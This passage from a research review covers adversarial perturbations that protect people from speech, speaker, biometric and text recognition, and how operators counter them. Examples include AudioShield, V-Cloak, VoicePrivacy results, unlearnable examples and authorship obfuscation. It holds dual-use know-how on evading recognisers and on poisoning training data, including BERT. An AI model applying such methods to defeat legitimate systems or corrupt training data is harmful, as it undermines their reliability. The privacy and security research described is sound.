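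Surrogate and target are even more closely related when a company downloads a public recogniser and fine-tunes it for its own use. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested this case with four public models: two versions of Whisper, a multilingual Wav2Vec2 and Meta's MMS. They fine-tuned each model separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of speech per language, to make 12 private recognisers. Using only the public models, they then computed untargeted perturbations with about 1/500 of the power of the speech.

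On average, the private recognisers had a word error rate of 16.4% on unaltered recordings and 92.6% on perturbed ones. The lowest rate on perturbed recordings was 68.4%, for the newer Whisper model in Polish. When Nafez and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the word error rate fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%.

Noise alone can't explain these errors. The researchers mixed the Polish recordings with a babble of voices that had about 16 times the power of the perturbation. Across three recognisers, the babble raised the word error rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, while the perturbation raised it by 74 to 77. The perturbation adds a faint hiss that would hardly disturb a human listener or obscure the words, since the perturbed speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility.

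The errors also differ in how easily an operator would notice them. Wav2Vec2 and MMS tend to break words into misspelled fragments. Whisper may repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Someone who reads only such a fluent transcript might not suspect a protective perturbation.

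### What an operator can do about it

Nafez and colleagues wrote from the operator's side, and most of their work concerns how to make a private recogniser resist such perturbations. Their method, also called TransferBreaker, changes the fine-tuning in three ways. It adds recordings perturbed against the public model, along with recordings perturbed against a mixture of the public model and the recogniser in training. It also adds a penalty,

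(1/D) ‖h(x + d) − h₀(x)‖²

where h₀(x) is the public model's internal representation of the unaltered recording, h(x + d) is the new recogniser's representation of the perturbed one, and D is the number of values compared. The penalty teaches the recogniser to represent a perturbed recording as if nobody had altered it.

After this training, the average word error rate on perturbed recordings was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% after standard adversarial training, which perturbs recordings only against the recogniser being trained. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell slightly, with the word error rate rising from 16.4% to 18.9%.

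A speaker who knows about the new training can build a similar recogniser and use it as the surrogate. The table shows word error rates for Whisper Medium, from the weakest surrogate to the strongest.

| Recogniser and surrogate | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public model as surrogate | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| TransferBreaker, no perturbation | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| TransferBreaker, public model as surrogate | 24.2% | 21.7% |
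| TransferBreaker, speaker's own copy trained on other speech | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| TransferBreaker, speaker's own copy trained on the same speech | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| TransferBreaker, the operator's recogniser itself | 57.5% | 58.3% |

Across three models and the same two languages, a copy trained on other speech produced an average word error rate of 43.1%. That would spoil many keyword searches, but an eavesdropper could often still work out what the conversation was about. The speaker would also have to know how the operator trained its recogniser. Recordings already online do not benefit, because their perturbations were computed against the public model.

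Fine-tuning this way takes the operator a moderate amount of computing time. On one consumer graphics card, fine-tuning Whisper Medium took about 21 hours, roughly 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Simply cleaning the recordings was less effective. A general denoiser left word error rates of 62% to 64%. A purification method based on a diffusion model lowered them to between 52% and 54%, but more than doubled the errors on unaltered speech.

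### Protecting a live conversation

The perturbations in these experiments are made for one recording at a time. The software needs the whole recording, and often the correct transcript, before it can start a search of dozens or thousands of steps. That works for a podcast, but not for a phone call. A universal perturbation avoids the problem, because the software computes it once and adds it to whatever the person says. The search minimises the average error over many recordings:

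choose d to minimise the average over x of L(f(x + d), t)

A perturbation that has to work on any sentence usually needs to be louder than one made for a single sentence, so early universal perturbations made speech unpleasant to listen to. AudioShield tries to avoid this by adding the perturbation to a latent of the speech instead of to the sound itself:

x′ = D(E(x) + d), with no value of d larger than 0.5

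The encoder E and the decoder D come from VITS, a text-to-speech model. Jin, Cao and colleagues computed d on DeepSpeech2, using a short command such as "open the door" as the target. The command only guides the search for d. In the published examples, the commercial services output wrong text other than the command, such as "most of the time" for "one season, they might do well".

The tool was tested on 2,000 clips of one to five seconds, using four commercial services and several open recognisers. The comparison methods were universal perturbations by Neekhara and colleagues and by Zong and colleagues, and a tool called AdvDDoS. The table shows word error rates and an automatic sound-quality score from 1 to 5.

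| Protection | Google | Amazon | iFlytek | Alibaba | Whisper | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% | – | 3.99 |
| Neekhara and colleagues | 43.1% | 44.6% | 108.6% | 95.4% | 41.3% | 1.71 |
| Zong and colleagues | 65.7% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 1.33 |
| AdvDDoS | 43.8% | 30.8% | 55.3% | 101.1% | 50.6% | 1.54 |
| AudioShield | 90.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 96.8% | 2.45 |

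AudioShield is the only one of the four that works well on every service. It also produced word error rates of 98% to 99% on Qwen-Audio and MooER, two recognisers built around large language models. These are strong results for a perturbation computed on one old recogniser, and they show that the near-zero rates for targeted transfer are weak evidence about protection. The tests took place by early 2025, and the companies may have updated their services since.

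The result depends on the command. All the figures in the table are for "open the door", one of the more effective commands. With it, iFlytek got at least half of the characters wrong in 80% of clips. Across ten commands, that share ranged from 56% to 82% and averaged 71%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the optimised perturbation, because AudioShield resynthesises all the speech, and that step alone may cause some recognition errors. The comparison gives no word error rate for speech passed through VITS with no perturbation or with a random one of the same size. Jin, Cao and colleagues also left out clips for which a service returned no text, although an empty transcript would suit most of AudioShield's users.

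The largest gap in the evidence is about how well people understand the speech these methods produce. In a survey, 49 people rated the quality of AudioShield's speech 2.9 out of 5 on average, and the other three methods between 1.2 and 1.6. The survey didn't ask them to write down what they heard, so there is no word error rate for people, and it is unknown how much of a conversation the intended listener would miss.

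In a live test, a laptop picked up speech from a loudspeaker half a metre away and processed it before sending it on. Each of the four commercial services failed on eight or nine of ten clips. The processing took about 0.4 seconds, which people would notice in conversation. Results were more mixed when protected clips were played aloud to voice assistants from half a metre away. Apple's Siri failed on eight of ten, Google Assistant on five and Amazon's Alexa on three.

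### Hiding only the important words

Such tools have been tested on commercial recognisers since at least 2018, when *HASP* reported word error rates of 51% to 77% on several, including Google's and Microsoft's. A more recent tool, *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), hides only keywords. It uses one language model to find them in a transcript and another to suggest plausible replacements. It then locates each keyword in the recording, makes it much quieter and covers it with a perturbation meant to make recognisers transcribe the replacement instead. It also stores in the file the information needed to undo the change, so that an authorised recipient can restore the original.

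Zhu and colleagues used a version of DeepSpeech as the surrogate, and it output the chosen replacements in 95% to 96.5% of clips. The tool hid the keywords from five other open recognisers in 85.5% to 100% of clips, and from Google's service in all 50 clips. Word error rates were mostly between 10% and 30%, because the tool leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

This provides little evidence about whether the perturbation itself transfers. The software reduces the volume of a keyword by a factor of up to 30, so a recogniser may fail because hardly any of the word is left. The software is also meant to keep people from hearing the keywords, so it is closer to a reversible bleep than to a protective perturbation. A test with the keywords quietened but not covered would have separated the two effects.

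### Opponents who know the tool

Jin, Cao and colleagues tried six countermeasures against AudioShield. Smoothing the sound or removing its high frequencies made almost no difference. Three others passed the protected speech through the encoder and decoder again, which made it unintelligible to both people and speech recognisers.

Detecting the perturbations worked better. They tend to make the transcript of the first three quarters of a clip disagree with the transcript of the whole clip, so a detector can compare the two. Given one protected and one ordinary clip, this method would pick out the protected one about 88% of the time. A weaker perturbation lowered the figure to 74%, but also gave less protection. An eavesdropper who detects protected calls doesn't learn what the speakers said, but does learn who is trying to hide something.

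None of the six countermeasures involved retraining a recogniser on AudioShield's output, the approach that worked best in the TransferBreaker experiments. AudioShield's code is public, so an operator could produce as much training data as it wanted. It isn't certain that this would work, because AudioShield changes speech differently from the perturbations that Nafez and colleagues used. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) describes a system that jams secret recordings with noise. When an opponent trained a speech-enhancement network on the jammed speech, recognition became worse. That result may not apply to AudioShield, because a jammer can use far more noise than a caller who wants to be understood.

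## Speaker, fingerprint, iris and gait recognition

AudioShield and similar tools hide what a person says, whereas speaker recognition software tries to identify who is speaking. Fingerprint, iris and gait recognition also try to identify a person, as facial recognition does. Many of these systems also compare embeddings, so the method behind Fawkes and LowKey could in principle work against them. In practice, much depends on whether people can alter a recording before the recognition system receives it.

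### Who controls the capture

Someone who uses Fawkes has the photograph before the operator does. The table shows how far this is true of other signals.

| Situation | What the sensor records | What the software compares | What the person can alter first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted voice recording | Sound | Embeddings of the voice | The file |
| Fingerprint reader | Image of the ridges | Points where ridges end or fork, or embeddings | The fingertip |
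| Iris scanner | Near-infrared photograph of the eye | Codes or embeddings of the iris pattern | What covers the eye, such as a contact lens |
| Street camera recording gait | Video of someone walking | Changing outlines of the body, or embeddings | Clothes, shoes and way of walking |

Fingerprint readers and iris scanners send their images straight to the operator's software, so the person never has a file to alter. Someone walking past a street camera may not know it is there. In all three cases, people can change only their body or what covers it. A physical change has to keep working when the finger presses harder, the eye turns or the walker is further away, whereas a perturbation added to a file stays exactly as it was computed.

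An experiment on stored fingerprint images therefore provides little evidence of what a person can do at a reader, because the person would have to edit the image between the sensor and the model. Anyone with that much access to the operator's system could probably delete the record instead.

People also often want a fingerprint reader or iris scanner to recognise them, because it unlocks their phone or lets them through a gate. The main danger is impersonation, in which the system accepts an attacker as somebody else. A high success rate for impersonation shows that the system is insecure, but not that people can avoid recognition, which requires only that the system fails to match them to their own record.

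A file-based cloak could still help someone who posts a close-up of their hand or eye, or a video of themselves walking. Making the cloak would require a fingerprint, iris or gait model as the surrogate, and only tests on other models of that kind, not on face or voice models, could show whether the protection transfers. Voice recordings are a much more common case, since people send and post them every day.

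### Equal error rate

A speaker recogniser converts each recording into an embedding, often called a voiceprint, and reports a match when the similarity between two voiceprints is above a threshold. It can miss a true match or accept a false one. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of missed and false matches are equal.

Suppose five pairs of recordings by the same speaker have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five pairs by different speakers have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.45, the recogniser rejects one of the five same-speaker pairs and accepts one of the five different-speaker pairs. Both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would accept every same-speaker pair but also two different-speaker pairs, while raising it to 0.65 would reject every different-speaker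 pair but also two same-speaker pairs.

People hiding their identity want a high equal error rate. At 50%, the scores are no better than chance. A rate of 20% would be far too high for a bank's login system, but it still gives a speaker only limited protection. If an investigator compares a recording with 1,000 suspects, one of whom is the speaker, about 200 of the others will match, and the speaker has an 80% chance of matching. The investigator can then rule out about 800 suspects, probably without ruling out the speaker.

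The rate is also an average, and some people may be much easier to recognise than average. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report an equal error rate of 4.6% for unprotected speech, which is the average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. With one of the protection systems they tested, the rate was 34% for women and only 20% for men.

### V-Cloak

The closest counterpart to Fawkes for voices is a tool by Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *V-Cloak*. It is meant to keep software from recognising a speaker while friends still hear the familiar voice. Instead of searching for a new perturbation for every recording, Deng and colleagues trained a network, G, that produces the altered recording x′ in one pass. A ten-second message takes about a tenth of a second. They trained G to minimise

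cos(V(x′), V(x)) + α · L_asr + β · L_psy + γ · ‖x′ − x‖₂

with no value in the recording changed by more than ε. V is the surrogate, a widely used speaker recogniser called ECAPA-TDNN, so the first term moves the voiceprint away from the original. L_psy penalises audible changes, and the last term limits the perturbation's overall size.

The L_asr term keeps the output of a speech recogniser, DeepSpeech2, close to its original output, so that the user can still dictate messages. Without this term, the average word error rate across several speech recognisers was 108%, compared with 7.7% for the full method and 6.2% for unaltered speech. A perturbation designed to hide the speaker can therefore also ruin the transcript unless its designers prevent this.

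Deng and colleagues tested V-Cloak on the surrogate and four other speaker recognisers: another neural network, two older statistical systems and a commercial service from iFlytek. The average equal error rate rose from 6.8% to 46.1%. In another test, V-Cloak and the recognisers shared no training data. The equal error rates of two recognisers with different designs from the surrogate still rose, from 5.7% to 44.7% and from 3.7% to 49.5%.

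This transfer is much better than researchers had expected. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, had concluded that perturbations computed with gradients almost never transfer between voice systems. Long output makes transfer between speech recognisers difficult, but a speaker recogniser doesn't have this problem because it makes one decision about the whole recording.

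However, the perturbation is fairly loud, as the speech has only about seven times the perturbation's power at the setting used for these results. Deng and colleagues compared V-Cloak with four other anonymisation tools but not with random noise of the same strength, so part of the effect may come from noise alone. At the weakest setting, where the speech has about 35 times the power of the perturbation, recognisers still failed to match 88% of recordings with their speakers. In a listening test, 102 participants rated how similar the altered and original voices sounded. Most ratings were between 7 and 10 out of 10, but the test used only five recordings.

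V-Cloak can also move a recording towards a chosen person's voiceprint. In one test of impersonation, 99.99% of recordings matched the chosen speaker. This ability matters for protection because an operator who also has V-Cloak can run suspects' known recordings through it before comparing them with the protected one. The table shows average equal error rates for the five recognisers.

| What the operator does | Equal error rate |
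|---|---|
| Compares unprotected recordings | 6.8% |
| Compares a protected recording with ordinary ones | 46.1% |
| Compresses the protected recording as an MP3 first | 36.8% |
| Runs the known recordings through V-Cloak, no chosen voice | 26.5% |
| Does the same, with a chosen voice that the operator knows | 36.5% |
| Does the same, with a chosen voice that the operator doesn't know | 42.6% |

Without a chosen voice, V-Cloak changes different recordings of one person in similar ways, so the altered recordings still resemble each other. A secret chosen voice largely prevents this resemblance, because the operator's altered recordings end up near a different voiceprint from the user's.

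Deng and colleagues left two harder tests for later. The first is speech that an opponent records with their own microphone, so it never passes through the user's software. Street cameras pose the same problem for countermeasures against facial recognition. The second is an operator who trains a recogniser on protected speech. V-Cloak is inherently weak against this because it deliberately keeps the voice recognisable to friends, and a recogniser can probably learn to identify a speaker whom people can still identify.

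### Replacing the voice

Speaker anonymisation makes a recording sound like someone else. The change is large and obvious, so it isn't a protective perturbation. The method suits a call centre that wants to analyse its calls without revealing who the customers are, but not someone sending a message to their family. It is useful evidence here because researchers have tested it for years against opponents who adapt to it.

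Most voice anonymisation systems separate the words and intonation from the speaker's voice, replace that voice with another speaker's, and resynthesise the recording. Others transcribe the recording and convert the transcript back into speech with a text-to-speech program.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions, has compared voice anonymisation systems since 2020. In the 2024 edition, which Tomashenko and colleagues describe, entrants had to hide the speaker's identity but preserve the words and the emotion. The attacker had several recordings of each suspect and a copy of the anonymisation system. It anonymised these recordings and about 360 hours of speech by 921 other people, then trained a speaker recogniser on the anonymised 360 hours so that the recogniser learned which traces of a voice survive anonymisation.

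Thirteen teams entered 36 systems, but only six reached an equal error rate of 40%, and some of those broke the rules. The highest rate, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech with Whisper and read it out with a synthetic voice. Its speech was easy to transcribe, with a word error rate of 3.8%, but it had lost most of the emotion. Software that had to choose between four emotions was right 31% of the time, compared with 71% on the original speech and the 25% expected from guessing. Systems that kept more of the original sound generally protected the speaker less well.

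### What happens when the opponent retrains

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, measured how much difference it makes when the opponent trains its recogniser on anonymised speech. LiveAnon anonymises live speech with a delay of about half a second. The table compares it with four other systems. The opponent knows the anonymisation system in both columns, but it has trained its recogniser on anonymised speech only in the second.

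| System | Recogniser trained on original speech | Recogniser trained on anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|
| DarkStream | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| TVTSyn | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon, one fixed voice | 47.2% | 15.9% |
| StreamVoiceAnon+ | 49.0% | 18.3% |
| LiveAnon | 48.8% | 32.3% |

Against the first opponent, all five systems seem to offer nearly perfect privacy and differ little. Against the second, they all offer less privacy, with equal error rates 16 to 33 percentage points lower, and LiveAnon is clearly the best.

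V-Cloak's 42.6% comes from a test against an opponent like the first, so it isn't evidence that V-Cloak would withstand retraining. The drop might be larger or smaller for V-Cloak, because it alters speech in a different way.

An attacker trained on anonymised speech isn't necessarily a strong one. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to identify speakers whose voices had been anonymised by seven of the systems from 2024. The best entries had equal error rates 7 to 18 percentage points lower than the original attacker's. Against six of the seven systems, the winning entry was a recogniser pretrained on ordinary speech, which the team fine-tuned on anonymised recordings by adjusting only a small number of added weights.

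The organisers concluded that the 2024 results had overestimated privacy, but that the best systems still kept the rate above 25%. Their later account (Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) is inconsistent about the four strongest entries from 2024, putting them at 20% or more in one passage and below 20% in another. Either way, systems that had seemed to keep the rate at 40% or more kept it far lower once other teams tried to break them.

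Part of the explanation is that many systems replace the voice but preserve the length of particular speech sounds and the rhythm of sentences, which also differ between people. What someone says can identify them too, and one team in the attacker competition trained its system only on text.

The 2026 edition uses a stronger opponent. According to Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, its recogniser is trained first on about 9,000 hours of speech that other programs have converted from one voice to another, then on speech from the anonymisation system under test. LiveAnon's equal error rate against this opponent is 18.0%, down from 32.3%. Some of the drop may be because the new test also compares men with women, and those pairs can be easier to tell apart.

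### Perturbing the known recordings

An opponent who wants to identify an anonymised speaker needs known recordings of the suspects, for example from social media. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) add perturbations to those recordings. Like Fawkes and LowKey, this is meant to spoil the opponent's reference material.

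The opponent has to run the known recordings through the same anonymisation system as the protected ones, or the two won't be comparable. The perturbation makes the system fail on them. The systems in this study, B4 and B5, first turn each short stretch of speech into a list of numbers, h, and then replace it with the nearest entry in a fixed list. To push as many stretches as possible to a wrong entry, Panariello and colleagues choose d to maximise

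(1/T) Σ |h_t(u + d) − h_t(u)|

where u is the recording and the sum runs over its T stretches. The search stops when 95% of the entries are wrong or after 700 steps. After anonymisation, the altered recording is mostly unintelligible, so there is little left for any speaker recogniser to compare.

This avoids the usual surrogate problem, because the protector chose the anonymisation system and can compute gradients through it directly. The table lists equal error rates for both systems against the opponents from 2024 and 2026. The limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation.

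| Perturbation | B4, 2024 opponent | B4, 2026 opponent | B5, 2024 opponent | B5, 2026 opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 21.3% |
| Limit of 0.05 | 36.6% | 20.0% | 35.8% | 26.3% |
| Limit of 0.1 | 41.2% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Limit of 0.3 | 46.7% | 44.5% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| No limit | 47.5% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.6% |

With a limit of 0.3, the stronger opponent does hardly better than chance. The perturbation, which has less than 1/2,000 of the speech's power, is also much quieter than V-Cloak's.

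Random noise probably accounts for little of this. When the opponent added much louder random noise to B4's perturbed recordings to drown out the perturbation, the equal error rate fell to between 20% and 22%. The noise removed most of the protection, leaving the error rate only 6 to 8 percentage points above that for unperturbed recordings.

A purification method trained on perturbed speech worked better for the opponent, almost completely removing the protection at every limit up to 0.3. Panariello and colleagues argue that their protection method still burdens the opponent because this kind of purification takes a lot of computing power. But as with Fawkes, the opponent has to train only once.

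The perturbations made for B4 also unintentionally disrupted a speech recogniser that shares no components with B4. Its word error rate rose from 1.9% to 29.6% with no limit on the perturbation, and to 7.0% with a limit of 0.3. A different speech recogniser had a word error rate of only 6.6% with the unlimited perturbation. The perturbations made for B5 had almost no effect on the first recogniser, even though B5's design is closer to that recogniser's than B4's is. Panariello and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

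In this rare case, a protected file disrupted a system with a different task, which is a drawback because the user wanted the recording to remain usable. The result also shows that similarity in design does not reliably predict which systems a file will disrupt.

None of these voice tools is evidence that one method works unchanged on two biometrics. V-Cloak applies the idea behind Fawkes to voices, but Deng and colleagues had to design a new network, choose a new surrogate model and limit the changes by what people can hear instead of what they can see. They tested it only on voices.

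Unlike altering the file that needs protection, perturbing the known recordings can help a speaker whose anonymised recordings are already public. But this works only if the opponent doesn't already have unaltered recordings of the speaker, and most people who have posted videos for years can't rule that out.

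## Text models and models trained on text with images

Text has no equivalent of the tiny pixel changes that add up across a photograph, because a word can only be kept or replaced. Text also offers few places to make a change. The film reviews in one common test collection, for example, have only about 19 words each. The distortion budget for text therefore has to be a rule about words rather than a number of brightness steps or decibels. Such a rule might let the software replace only one word per text, and only with a similar one.

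Researchers have nevertheless adapted one image protection to text: unlearnable examples, the altered training data that SafeSpeech also produces from voice recordings.

### Unlearnable examples for images

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two nested minimisations for images, which fit the perturbations and a surrogate model together to make the training error L small. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The software trains the surrogate for a few steps on the altered pictures, adjusts the perturbations to reduce the error, and repeats until the surrogate makes hardly any errors.

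Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat. The usual training error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training raises the network's score for "cat" in proportion to the remaining 40%. If a perturbation raises the probability to 99%, the error is about 0.01 and the correction is 40 times smaller. The perturbation is a shortcut, a cue that gives the right label without the cat, so the network learns little from the cat itself.

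Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. A ResNet-18 network trained on unprotected pictures classified 95% of unaltered test pictures correctly, while one trained on protected pictures classified 16% to 20% correctly. Three other networks trained on the same protected pictures scored between 13% and 29%, so the protection transferred well between image classifiers.

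How much of this is due to optimisation depends on whether pictures share a perturbation. Random noise is almost harmless when it differs for each picture. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a network trained with random noise still scored 94.1%, compared with 24.2% for one trained with optimised perturbations. But when all pictures of a class share one pattern, even a random pattern eventually spoils the training, because it reveals the class. Huang and colleagues found that an operator can avoid this by stopping the training early, but that this doesn't work against optimised patterns.

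Their test on faces shows a more serious limit. They protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. A classifier trained on this set correctly named the protected people in 16% of unaltered photographs, and everyone else in 86%. However, the same network was still good at judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person. It had learned to compute useful embeddings from the other 10,525 people, and most recognition systems only need embeddings. These comparisons failed only when all 10,575 people used the protection.

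Protected pictures also don't damage a model that has enough other data. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, accuracy was about 87%, slightly above the 84% from training on the unprotected fifth alone. That may satisfy a user who only wants their own pictures to be useless to the operator, but it won't satisfy someone who hopes to make scraping unprofitable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to lower accuracy further by moving pictures of different classes closer together, so that even the best possible classifier would confuse them. With half the training data protected, their method lowered accuracy to 69.7%, whereas the earlier one left it at 92.5%.

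Unprotected data can also help an operator clean the protected files. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, trained a diffusion model on similar unprotected pictures and used it to purify the protected ones. A standard classifier could then learn from the purified pictures.

### From pixels to words

Li, Liu and Gao kept the two nested minimisations for text but replaced the gradient steps on pixels with a search for substitute words. A text model also represents each word as an embedding, and the gradient shows how the error would change if that embedding moved slightly. For each position p in the text, the software looks for the word s that minimises

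e_s · g_p

where e_s is the embedding of s and g_p is the gradient at position p. One matrix multiplication gives this score for every word at every position.

The score is only a rough guide because replacing one word with another is not a small change. In an example with an untrained network, the predicted drop in error was 0.0004 and the actual drop was 0.0098. The predicted direction was right, which is enough for the search to rank candidates.

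To preserve the meaning, Li, Liu and Gao changed only one word per text and at first required the new word to be fairly similar to the old one. Their similarity threshold of 0.5 allowed "award-winning" to replace "charming". A threshold of 0.9 gave "lovely", but synonyms this close gave poor protection. The 0.5 threshold also allowed replacements that made no sense, such as changing a film's "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief" in one review. The researchers dropped the similarity rule for news articles and question-answering passages because suitable words were too hard to find.

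The substitutions prevented learning, and the most effective ones came from the start of the process, when the surrogate was still untrained. Li, Liu and Gao examined these and found that each class had its own substitute words, with no overlap, so the words in effect identified the correct class. In the news articles, five words per class accounted for more than 90% of the changes, and most changes were near the end of the text. In the question-answering passages, the changes were right next to the answer and in effect marked its location.

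A person can write such a code by hand. Li, Liu and Gao put an exclamation mark at the end of positive film reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones. For question answering, they placed a symbol around the answer. They had found the patterns with two small networks, then tested the symbols on BERT for classification and RoBERTa for question answering. These models were about 30 and 50 times larger than the small networks and had already been trained on large amounts of text, but the symbols stopped both from learning the tasks. In another test, the researchers inserted the letter "a" into every training article about world news and left the other categories alone. BERT then correctly classified 1.5% of unaltered world news articles and 93% of articles in the other categories.

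This is strong transfer to unseen models, but Fawkes and LowKey rely on a different kind. The unseen models were trained on the handmade symbols, not on the word substitutions computed with a surrogate. Any model that learns from the labels can use a symbol that always accompanies one of them, just as it can use a random pattern shared by a whole class of pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether text models share the weaknesses that make other perturbations transfer.

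The symbols also require writers to know which categories the operator will use, and everyone who writes in a category has to agree on its symbol. When 95% of film reviews carried the symbols, adding those reviews to the remaining 5% raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with 6 points for the same reviews without symbols. That is a good result, but it required almost everyone to take part. An operator who notices the at signs can also delete them with one command. Li, Liu and Gao acknowledge that methods for removing biases from data might defeat such simple patterns.

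Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Nobody has labelled that text as positive or negative, so a symbol has no label to indicate. The experiments covered classification and question answering, so they don't show that anyone can keep a blog post from being useful in training a chatbot.

### Hiding an author

The closest equivalent to hiding a face in text is authorship obfuscation, or rewriting a text so that software can't tell who wrote it. An attribution model learns the habits of known authors from their texts, such as their vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure, and then predicts the most likely author of an anonymous text. Like Fawkes users, writers who obfuscate their texts want people to see what they share but don't want software to identify them.

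Some tools use an attribution model as a surrogate. *Mutant-X* makes many small random changes to a text, keeps the versions that preserve the meaning and make the true author look less likely, and changes those again. Other methods need no surrogate, such as translating the text into French and back. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) tested both on 500 English texts and found that some texts were much easier to disguise than others. But the task was to identify which language model had generated a text, so the results may not apply to human authors.

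Text tools that rely on a surrogate model, like those for faces and voices, have difficulty against other models. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) reports that earlier obfuscators worked poorly when the investigator used a different attribution model from the one inside the tool. Combining several attribution models in the tool made the disguise transfer much better. LowKey and AntiFake also improved when their developers added surrogates, so using several surrogates seems to carry over to text.

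Text obfuscation also faces an adaptive opponent. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) describes an investigator who runs texts by known authors through the available obfuscators and trains an attribution model on the results. The investigator may also train a detector to identify disguised texts. As with Fawkes and LowKey, anyone who can obtain the obfuscation tool can do this.

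Those two studies predate today's language models, which can rewrite a whole text in another person's style instead of changing a few words. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) combines such imitation with line-by-line paraphrasing and translation through several languages in turn. Its language model is small enough to run on the writer's computer and can imitate a new persona in each round. The paper also cites Srivastava and colleagues, who concluded that language models make a writer's style much easier to forge.

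A forged style doesn't guarantee that the real author stays anonymous, because an investigator can also use a language model and train it on rewritten texts. A faithful rewrite also has to keep the facts and opinions, which may identify a writer who mentions their town, their employer and an unusual illness. Anonymised speech has the same weakness. Heavy rewriting is closer to replacing a voice than to adding a protective perturbation, because readers who know the author may no longer recognise their writing.

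### Captions and pictures together

Social media posts often combine a photograph with text, and some models are trained on such pairs. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and one for captions. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Because there are no class labels, the model cannot learn to associate noise added only to the image with a short, fixed label.

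Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, solved this by adding a few words to the front of each caption. Their objective is

min over f, d and t of L(f(I + d, t ⊕ T))

where I is the picture, T is the caption and t ⊕ T is the caption with the words t in front. The software adjusts the image noise d by gradient steps and chooses the words by a search much like the one for unlearnable text. It also shuffles the captions among the pictures while keeping the added words in place, which ties the noise to the added words instead of to the rest of the caption.

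Researchers trained CLIP from scratch on protected image-caption pairs from three datasets, then used it to retrieve captions for unaltered images. The table shows how often a correct caption was among the first ten results. The noise budget was the same in every row.

| Training data | Flickr8K (8,000 pictures) | Flickr30K (31,000) | MS-COCO (123,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 22.7% | 46.5% | 65.1% |
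| Image noise that raises the error | 12.9% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| Image noise that lowers the error | 13.8% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| The same objective, with three added words | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Random guessing | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the protection to the combination of noise and words. That fits the smallest collection, where the words account for most of the protection, but on MS-COCO the image noise alone protects just as well by this measure. The second row is a partial control for noise. On MS-COCO, noise of the same size but with the opposite aim had almost no effect, so the protection there can't come merely from making the pictures noisy. The comparison has no row for the added words alone, so their separate effect is unknown.

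The words are also conspicuous. One protected caption begins "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs". When Liu and colleagues restricted the search to more natural phrases, the caption began "There he saw", but the protection was weaker.

All these perturbations came from a surrogate whose image encoder was a ResNet-50. Two other CLIP models, one with a ResNet-101 encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), learned little from the same files when trained from scratch. On Flickr30K, the typical position of the correct caption in the results fell from about 10th to 404th for the ResNet-101 model and 343rd for the ViT-B/32 model.

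The results were different when the operator fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models, as a real operator probably would. Liu and colleagues used photographs of 200 celebrities and gave them new names, since CLIP already linked their faces to the real ones. After fine-tuning on unprotected pairs, the right match was among the three models' first ten results in 81% to 94% of cases. When the pairs were protected with three added words and image noise, this fell to 6.7% on the ResNet-50 and 6.0% on the held-out ResNet-101, but on ViT-B/32 it was still 93.3%, against 94% without protection. ViT-B/32 had been vulnerable when trained from scratch, so its design alone probably doesn't explain the failure, and its pretraining may matter too.

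### Large vision-language models

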